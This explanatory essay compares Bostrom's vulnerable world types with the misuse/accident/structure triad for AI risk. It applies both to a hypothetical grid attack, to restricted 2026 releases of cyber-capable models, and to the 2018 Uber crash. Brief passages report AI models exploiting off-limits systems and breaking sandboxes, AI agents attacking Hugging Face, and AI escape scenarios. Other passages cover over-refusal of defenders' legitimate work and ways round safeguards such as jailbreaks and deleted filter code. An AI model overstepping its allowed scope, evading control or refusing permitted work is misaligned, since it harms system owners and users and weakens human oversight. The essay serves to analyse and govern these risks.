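# Who Holds Dangerous Capability and What Causes the Harm: Two Ways to Classify Technological Risk

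## The two schemes and the questions they ask

Technological risk is the chance that an invention, or the way people use it, will do serious harm. People trying to reduce it usually start by dividing it into kinds, because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another. Background checks on laboratory staff, for example, will not catch an error in a physicist's calculation. Two such divisions appeared in 2019. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorts dangerous technologies by how many actors could use them to devastate civilization, what would lead those actors to do it, and whether present-day governance could stop them. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, covers only artificial intelligence (AI) and sorts its risks by cause: a person's misuse of a system, an accident in which the system behaves as nobody intended, or the structure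 of incentives in which people build and use it.

The four types in Bostrom's vulnerable world scheme differ largely in capability distribution, meaning how many actors, and what kinds, can cause a given harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's triad classifies harms by causal source, meaning whether a harm traces back to a person's intent, a system's unintended behaviour, or the incentives and environment around both.

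The two schemes come from researchers connected to the same institute. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied humanity's long-run prospects and closed in 2024. Allan Dafoe ran the Center for the Governance of AI inside that institute, and Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, was a research affiliate there. In his paper, Bostrom thanks Dafoe and others for their comments.

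Bostrom's scheme reached the public first. He put a working paper online in 2018, and the economist Robin Hanson replied to it on his blog on 16 November, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson 2018). The forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces the working paper's definitions, which already give all four types in their final wording. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on 11 February 2019, and the journal *Global Policy* published Bostrom's article on 6 September.

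Bostrom wanted to cast doubt on the assumption that the world can manage the downside of any technology after it is invented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote for officials. Governments had by then adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and the two feared that these plans would address too narrow a range of problems with too few solutions.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones have both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care or wisdom.

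Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom supposes that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell colleagues why they should stay silent, and other physicists would have discovered the method on their own. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the banned physicists to guess at the reason for it. Confiscating all glass, metal and batteries would have been close to impossible, so people in many cities would eventually have built the device.

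From this case Bostrom generalizes to the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, it holds, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of.
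- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The word "semi-anarchic" refers to some anarchy among individuals as well as the absence of a world government. Bostrom points out that murder persists even in well-run states that try hard to prevent it, and that the consequences of this anarchy would grow enormously if individuals had more destructive tools. The three features serve as his governance baseline, the level of law, policing and international coordination that a classification takes as given. People disagree about how well any such baseline fits the actual world.

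Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as an event at least as severe as one that kills 15 per cent of all people alive or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. By comparison with the economic threshold, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom names a separate version of the hypothesis for human extinction, but he chose a lower threshold here because he wanted to mark the point at which people who dislike mass surveillance or world government might reasonably accept them as the lesser evil.

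Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The urn metaphor can make the hypothesis sound stronger than it is. One commenter in the forum thread objected that the image makes disaster look inevitable if people keep drawing, and suggested that each ball drawn may change the colour of those left inside. On this view, a century of medical progress has lightened the ball that stands for a man-made pandemic. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since he makes devastation conditional on the default condition persisting. He also amends the metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour before anyone draws them.

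### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", in which a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to create such a vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not have a Type-1 vulnerability. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the world would have one, because only one such group anywhere would need to succeed.

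Suppose that *N* people are able to carry out an attack and that each has an independent chance *p* of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent when a million people are able, and over 99 per cent when five million are. For weapons that destroy one city at a time, the expected number of attacks, *N* × *p*, matters more than the chance of at least one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which today would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Hundreds of them could each ruin a city without conspiring.

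This is also why he expects little from efforts to make people less destructive. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing users a given black ball would need to cause a catastrophe, and the number could fall anywhere within a range of several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual shifts it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the range spans four orders, the halving changes the outcome in roughly 7 or 8 per cent of cases.

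In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so or to risk doing so. The scenario is "safe first strike," a cold war in which whichever side fires its nuclear weapons first can destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation. Fear of the other side is enough to motivate an ordinary government to strike, even without unusual malice. Changing motives is more promising here than in Type-1 because only a handful of actors would have to change. Bostrom remarks that the scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

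Type-2a also covers harm that nobody wants. A government or company may gain from a gamble while the rest of the world bears part of the risk without having chosen it or being paid for it. This is called a risk externality. Bostrom counts such a situation as Type-2a if the possible loss is large enough and the incentive to gamble is strong enough.

A Type-2b vulnerability involves a great many actors, none of whom could do much damage alone. Each gains from a slightly damaging act, and together these acts devastate civilization. Bostrom's scenario is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C. To show how weak the temptation can be, he imagines an act that saves each person who does it a fraction *X* of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half of humanity does it. He suspects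 that an *X* below 1 per cent would tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to resist any gain below 2 per cent, that would avert disaster only if the gain were between 1 and 2 per cent.

The remaining cause, bad luck, produces Type-0 vulnerabilities, in which a technology has a hidden hazard and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a particle physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter, including the whole planet, into an exotic form called strange matter. Good intentions alone do not make a case Type-0. Bostrom also asks whether the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated properly, each expecting the benefits to exceed the costs. If they would have waited but for their rivalry, he blames the failure to coordinate and classes the case as Type-2a.

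The types matter to Bostrom because they call for different remedies. He argues that only extremely effective preventive policing could reliably stop the lone attacker of Type-1. Better domestic policing does little against a Type-2a vulnerability, where the states themselves are the danger, so he looks to global governance. For a slow-building Type-2b problem such as emissions, governments can penalize polluters after the fact and tolerate a few cheats, but they first have to agree on rules.

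### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe began with the prevailing division of AI risk into misuse and accident. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include fake video for political disruption and small drones that work as flying bombs. People who worry about misuse look for ways to keep powerful systems out of the wrong hands, such as reviewing research before publication. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. The usual remedies are technical. Engineers try to make systems interpretable, so that people can see something of how they work, and robust, so that an unfamiliar situation does not cause a catastrophic failure.

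Under this wording, misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, would fall under accident. Some later lists give it its own category. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) does so in its taxonomy of safety risks, and its parallel taxonomy of ethics risks has a category for people who intentionally use a system to cause harm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the two-way division tends to stop at the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. This last step is the proximate cause, and the earlier conditions that made it likely are the distal causes. An analyst who looks only at the proximate cause will think of remedies that act there, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, and may miss better chances to intervene earlier.

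Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective to the categories of misuse and accident. Structural risk arises from how technology shapes incentives and environments, or from how these in turn shape decisions about technology. With misuse and accidents, a change in one agent would make the harm much less likely. A malicious person might have other motives or lack access, or an engineer might be more careful or competent. The structural perspective starts from situations in which changing one agent would not make the harm much less likely, because somebody else in the same position would face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) quotes a later example from Dafoe. The combustion engine contributed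 to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, yet it is hard to fault any one person or group for negligence or ill will.

AI and the structure influence each other. In one direction, AI changes the structure. For example, many analysts worry that AI will strengthen attack more than defence in computer networks. If it does, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's systems before a crisis, and crises will escalate faster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also include some economic harms: monopoly, if AI favours big companies; job losses, if it makes machines a cheaper substitute for workers; and the erosion of privacy. All of these could happen even if every system worked as designed and nobody obviously misused one.

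In the other direction, existing structure affects what people do with AI. The article cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on autonomous weapons. Officials like him knew that such weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but Work still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If such a weapon then killed the wrong people, the deaths would look like an accident, but a full account would have to include the military competition that led the United States to deploy it. This leaves open whether structural risk is a third category or a way of looking at the other two.

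One actor's good behaviour rarely solves a structural problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommended that governments bring social scientists and historians into AI policy, since many of them study how wars and other bad outcomes come about without anyone intending them. They also recommended that people start work on shared norms and institutions early, while relations are still fairly calm.

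### Conditions and causes

Bostrom classifies conditions that a world can be in. A vulnerability begins when a dangerous capability becomes available and ends when protection becomes affordable or the capability disappears, so a world may be vulnerable for years without anyone being harmed. He judges whether a world is vulnerable by what would happen if the semi-anarchic default condition persisted. If bombs were as easy to make as in the Szilard story and a civilization learned to intercept every would-be bomber, the Type-1 vulnerability would still exist, but he would call the world "stabilized" with respect to it. His scheme counts only vulnerabilities that could lead to harm at or above the threshold of devastation.

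Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify the causes of harm of any size. Their triad covers a single fatal car crash as well as a nuclear war. They set no threshold and define no standard level of governance against which to judge a case.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a later work on AI, separates the two ideas within one model. It uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to escape human control. The "catalyst" is whatever then triggers the escape, which the *Playbook* identifies as misalignment or malfunction. It compares the state to a powder keg and the catalyst to a spark. In these terms, Bostrom's types are kinds of vulnerability, while misuse and accident are kinds of catalyst.

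The triad is more than a list of last causes, because the structural perspective was added to trace harm further back. There it overlaps with Bostrom's scheme. It prompts analysts to ask, among other questions, whether a technology produces dangerous capabilities that could easily spread, which is the worry behind Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom also defines both of his Type-2 vulnerabilities by incentives, and he traces civilization's exposure to two "structural properties" of the world order, its weak preventive policing and its weak global governance.

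The two schemes can still lead a reader to start in different places. Nielsen's essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *ASI existential risk*, starts from capability. He sees the fundamental danger as the raw power such systems would confer and how much easier they would make it to build other dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever goes "rogue". He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the whole danger because they find one cause of it, a rogue system, implausible.

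### A blackout, sorted twice

An invented case illustrates both kinds of question. Suppose a programmer publishes an AI tool that can break into the control systems of a city's electricity grid and keep the power off for two weeks. The tool costs a few hundred dollars to run. Someone uses it on a city of two million people. Water pumps stop, hospitals run short of fuel, and people die.

Bostrom would first ask how many people could run the tool, how much damage one use does, how many uses would add up to devastation, and whether the police could stop an attack beforehand. One blackout is far below his threshold, so reaching it would take many. He notes that hackers have already crippled city services to extort money, and that far more people are probably willing to do that than would use a nuclear weapon. If ten million people could run the tool and one in 100,000 of them did, a hundred cities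 would lose power. Even that would fall short if crews restored the power and engineers closed the security hole within a month. To reach the threshold through economic loss, blackouts would have to outpace repairs and halve world output for more than a decade.

An analyst using the triad starts from this particular blackout and works backwards. They ask whether someone switched the power off deliberately or the tool did something its user never intended. They also ask why the grid was so exposed. Perhaps no utility wanted to pay for protection that its competitors went without. Finally, they ask why the programmer published the tool untested. Perhaps a rival was about to release a similar one.

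Small changes to the story alter the answers:

| What happens | Vulnerable world scheme | The triad |
|---|---|---|
| One extortionist blacks out one city | No type, because the harm is far below the threshold | Misuse |
| Thousands of people attack separately, faster than crews can repair the grids, and world output halves for over a decade | Type-1 | Misuse, with structural questions about the exposed grids |
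| Two states have the tool, and each stands to gain by disabling the other's grid first | Type-2a, if the strikes would pass the threshold | Structural risk, through AI's effect on the states' incentives |
| Thousands of utilities each save a little by skipping protection, until a fault in one grid spreads to nearly all of them and the damage lasts for years | Type-2b, if the damage passes the threshold | Structural risk behind an accident |
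| A utility tests the tool on its own grid, and it spreads to others through a flaw nobody suspected | Type-0, if the harm passes the threshold and well-coordinated actors would also have run the test | Accident |

The second case differs from the first in the number of attackers and the scale of the damage, but the cause is still misuse. If the police could detect every copy of the tool as it started up and stop nearly all of them in time, Bostrom would consider the world stabilized against it. The tool would still present a Type-1 vulnerability, because he defines the type by what would happen in the semi-anarchic default condition. In the triad, the occasional attack that still got through would be misuse.

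## Restricted release of AI models with strong cyber capabilities: counting who can do harm

The blackout tool is hypothetical, but in 2026 two AI companies had to decide who should be able to use models that find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, both limited access to their strongest cyber capabilities to a small number of approved users. These cases show companies trying to control how capability is distributed, and they give some idea of how long such control can last. They are not examples of a Type-1 vulnerability, because an ordinary cyberattack would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold of devastation.

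### Who received which model

By early April 2026, Anthropic had given about 50 organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The announcement, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and describes the aim as giving defenders a "head start". On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 additional organizations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. It did not make the model generally available because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities, and knew of no other developer that had them.

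Only a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable's safeguards stop everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to those who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned the release for February and took four more months to build protections, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

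On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Two weeks later, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that the government had allowed select organizations to use Mythos again.

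In October, Anthropic replaced a single level of vetted access with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company reasoned that a security team and a criminal need the same skills to find a flaw, so its general models block most cyber work, while defenders who prove who they are can get more access. By November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains.

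OpenAI also restricted access to the strongest cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. In August it warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on 3 September that Astra met this definition. OpenAI released Astra to the public with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would be able to use its full power. OpenAI's next planned step was to extend advanced defensive work to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for security professionals.

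OpenAI said it restricted the release to help companies prevent attacks without also helping attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. That commercial interest and competition from other developers are both reasons to widen access.

OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber in November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of Astra built to keep vulnerability research within its authorized scope. At first, only some members of the upper tier, Daybreak Red, could use it. Individual researchers need an invitation, an identity check and a physical security key, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*.

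The resulting arrangements look like this, with the details of Anthropic's tiers taken from its help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Access | Cyber work it allows | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Everyday secure coding, with high-risk tasks blocked | The public |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Verified organizations and individuals |
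| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and the writing of attack code | Organizations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, malware analysis, testing repairs | Approved defenders |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Authorized vulnerability research and testing of attack code, using specialized models | Approved organizations, and individuals by invitation for GPT-6 Cyber |

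A model's name is therefore a poor guide to how many people hold a capability. Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, but they can't do everything a Red Team user can. Estimating how many people hold a capability requires counting those who can get a model to complete an attack.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

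The chance that at least one of *N* capable people attacks is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, as before, with *q* now standing for each person's independent probability of attacking in a given year. Setting *q* at one in a million, Bostrom's rough figure for the apocalyptic residual, gives these results:

| People able to attack | Chance of an attack in a year | The same with *q* halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
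| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 300,000 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

Five thousand is roughly the number of people who would have had Mythos Preview in June if each of 200 partners had given it to 25 employees. The row for 300,000 counts one person for each of the "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic forecasts will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of the danger from either company's customers.

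While *N* is small, the chance of a first attack is almost exactly *N* × *q*, so ten times as many holders means ten times the risk. Beyond a few million holders, further spread hardly changes that chance, though it still increases the number of attacks.

The acceptable number of holders depends on *q*, the chance that any one holder would attack in a given year. If *q* is one in a million, a society could accept about 10,000 holders and keep the yearly chance of an attack below 1 per cent. Extortion tempts many more people than mass murder does. If one holder in a thousand would try it in a given year, ten holders would bring the yearly chance of an attempt to about 1 per cent, and a thousand would bring it to 63 per cent. An extortion attempt also does much less harm, so a society might reasonably accept a higher chance of one.

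The last column of the table helps explain Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives. Halving *q* halves the risk from a thousand holders but makes almost no difference with ten million. His low estimate of the benefit of halving the apocalyptic residual also rests on uncertainty about how many attackers a catastrophe would take. He imagines a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and he treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could kill one million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone.

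Reaching Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths would take 1,200 attackers in the first case, 120 in the second, 12 in the third, two in the fourth and one in the last. Halving the number of people ready to attack from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent devastation in any of the five cases, and halving it from 2,000 to 1,000 would prevent it only in the first. Averaged over the possible numbers of attackers, the improvement from halving is about 6 per cent, within his range of 5 to 10.

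Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology, when using it still takes special equipment or training. He argues that if only workers in one type of laboratory can use a dangerous biological method, closer screening of job applicants could make a real difference and allow time for other measures. Restricted release is meant to create the same situation by limiting who can use a model.

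### Two assumptions in the formula

The formula treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely to be true. Bostrom expects that once someone had destroyed a city with an easily made bomb, people everywhere would think of it as something they could do. A war or political crisis could also make many people more willing to do harm at the same time.

Suppose *q* still averages one in a million, but is zero in nine years out of ten and ten in a million in the tenth. A million holders would then produce at least one attack in about 10 per cent of years instead of 63 per cent. The average would still be one attack a year, with about ten in each bad year. For a pathogen that needs only a single release, this clustering lowers the risk. For attacks on electricity grids, it could increase the damage, because ten blackouts at once might overwhelm repair crews who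 could have handled one a year. AI agents with aims of their own, like the OpenAI agents that attacked the online AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, may act even less independently than people if they run on the same model.

The formula also assumes that people who are able to attack are as likely to want to as anyone else. Early holders may well be safer than average, since many have passed background checks and have careers to lose. But people who want to do harm seek the means to do it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Once anyone who looks for a capability can get it, people with bad intentions will probably be overrepresented among its holders.

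This could make ending a restriction more dangerous than the change in *N* suggests. If a thousand vetted holders each have a one in ten million chance of attacking in a given year, the expected number of attacks is 0.0001 a year. If a million unvetted people then get the same capability and *q* rises to one in a million, the expected number is one a year. The expected number of attacks has grown ten-thousandfold, while the number of holders has grown only a thousandfold.

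Vetting is meant to keep *q* low among the people given access. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires an organization to confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and protects their logins against phishing. An in-house team must also document its work, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report. Most of these requirements establish identity, competence or account security, and only the background checks relate at all directly to motive. Account security still affects the number of holders, because anyone who steals a login becomes one without being approved.

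### How long a restriction can last

In the triad, a criminal's use of Mythos to rob a bank would be misuse whether 50 organizations or 50 million people had the model. Counting holders takes account of that number, which changes over time and which a company only partly controls. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's announcement of a Critical model in September suggests that at least one competitor had such a model sooner, though OpenAI released its model with safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available.

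Competitors can also copy a capability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, others do this to Claude illicitly and at industrial scale, and the protections in Fable 5.2 reduced the data they could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Amodei told interviewers that distillation in itself is not a serious commercial threat to Anthropic. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* reports that he worries more about a copy that has the dangerous abilities without the restrictions on them.

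Restrictions on a capability stop working once it appears in an open-weight model, because the developer has published the trained parameters and anybody can run the model. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that most safeguards work only while the developer runs the model and users reach it over the internet. People could run early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion themselves and disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. An open-weight release is as hard to reverse as drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. A company's vetting can therefore keep a capability scarce for, at most, the time it takes an open-weight model to match the best restricted one.

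Even before that point, withdrawing a model takes the capability away only from people who have no other way to do the same thing. Anthropic objected to the June order partly on these grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. If so, switching Fable off did almost nothing to limit who could find those flaws. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and the government's letter did not give details of its concern.

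Bostrom thinks restricting access works well against some moderate threats. But he concludes from cases like the easily made bomb that it is not a general solution, and that censorship is at best a temporary measure. Anderljung and Hazell are somewhat more favourable to restriction. They accept that determined people might train their own models, but still think it is worth reducing the number of actors who can cause harm.

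A model may also supply only one of several things an attacker needs. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it would look for poisons. The program listed over 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on a 2015 laptop. An attacker would still have to make and spread the substances, so more people can run such a program than can poison anyone with it.

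Hong and colleagues tested the practical side of this problem in a randomized laboratory trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. The trial measured whether AI models from mid-2025 improved the novices' laboratory work, and found no significant effect on the primary outcome. This is some evidence that chatbots don't quickly turn beginners into capable biologists, although a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models were over a year older than Mythos 5.2. The trial also provides little evidence about hacking, because an attacker can do most of the work of a cyberattack on a computer, where an AI agent can take over the steps that a novice would get wrong.

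### Motives and defenders

Counting the holders of a capability does not explain why any of them might cause harm. The count includes both the thief and the well-meaning tester whose AI agent breaks into a system outside the agreed target. Atom Heart Magazine reports a test that used decoy systems outside the assignment. Without explicit safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous general model, exploited an off-limits system in 49.5 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent. Vetting users would not have produced this difference; OpenAI changed how the model behaves. The triad draws attention to this kind of remedy because it has a separate category for accidents.

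Counting potential attackers also leaves out what defenders gain from wider access. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review of 27 software projects in which maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Once people install a repair, it protects them against every attacker who would have used the flaw. Giving more people access can therefore reduce the total harm even though it raises *N*. But the benefit takes time, because flaws must be checked, disclosed and repaired, which Anthropic says is now the bottleneck.

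Refusing access to defenders hinders their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

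Anderljung and Hazell use what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff to judge whether a restriction is worthwhile. They multiply two ratios. The first is the total harm of misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is how strongly the restriction affects misuse divided by how strongly it affects legitimate use. If the product is above one, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

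Suppose that one request in a thousand is malicious, and a filter stops 90 per cent of malicious requests and 5 per cent of legitimate ones. The filter is worth having only if the average malicious request does at least 55 times as much harm as the average legitimate one does good. That ratio is easy to believe for requests to write ransomware for a hospital network, but doubtful for requests to explain a known flaw. This favours varying the rules by user and task.

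In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 with Defense Access was blocked at some point in 46 of 50 attempts at offensive tasks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad*. With Red Team Access, nothing was blocked and the model completed 34. The test covers only offensive tasks, so it does not measure how often the filter stops legitimate defensive work. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and considers the safeguards equally robust. If all the blocks that disappeared had been false alarms, the same reduction would cut the 5 per cent in the example to 2. The filter would then be worth having once a malicious request did about 22 times as much harm as a legitimate one did good.

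## The Tempe self-driving car death of 2018: immediate and background causes

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody meant to hurt her, so counting the people capable of such harm does little to explain her death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show why analysts need to look at incentives even when a harm looks like an accident.

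Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. They were responding to early commentary that blamed the car's vision system. In their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted that more and better engineers might have helped, but thought that preventing similar crashes also meant changing these career and market pressures, usually through regulation and legal liability.

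The official findings came nine months after their article, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) confirms parts of their account and corrects others.

### What the investigators found

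The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat, where her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It was dark, but the street lights were on and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced her:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
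|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the system predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The system registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
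| 1.2 | The system registers a bicycle fully in the car's path, too late to steer around it, and holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the system begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

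Once the system registered an emergency, Uber's limits on braking applied. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, so it had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just reduce the impact.

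Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, but for different reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were therefore right that design decisions had weakened the braking, and that fear of an oversensitive system had motivated one of them. But the commentators who blamed the car's vision were also partly right, because the car recognized the danger long after it detected Herzberg. Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. Uber limited the increase in the car's deceleration to 5 metres per second squared each second. Starting from no braking, a car under that limit slows by only about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds, so it would still have hit Herzberg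 at about 35 mph.

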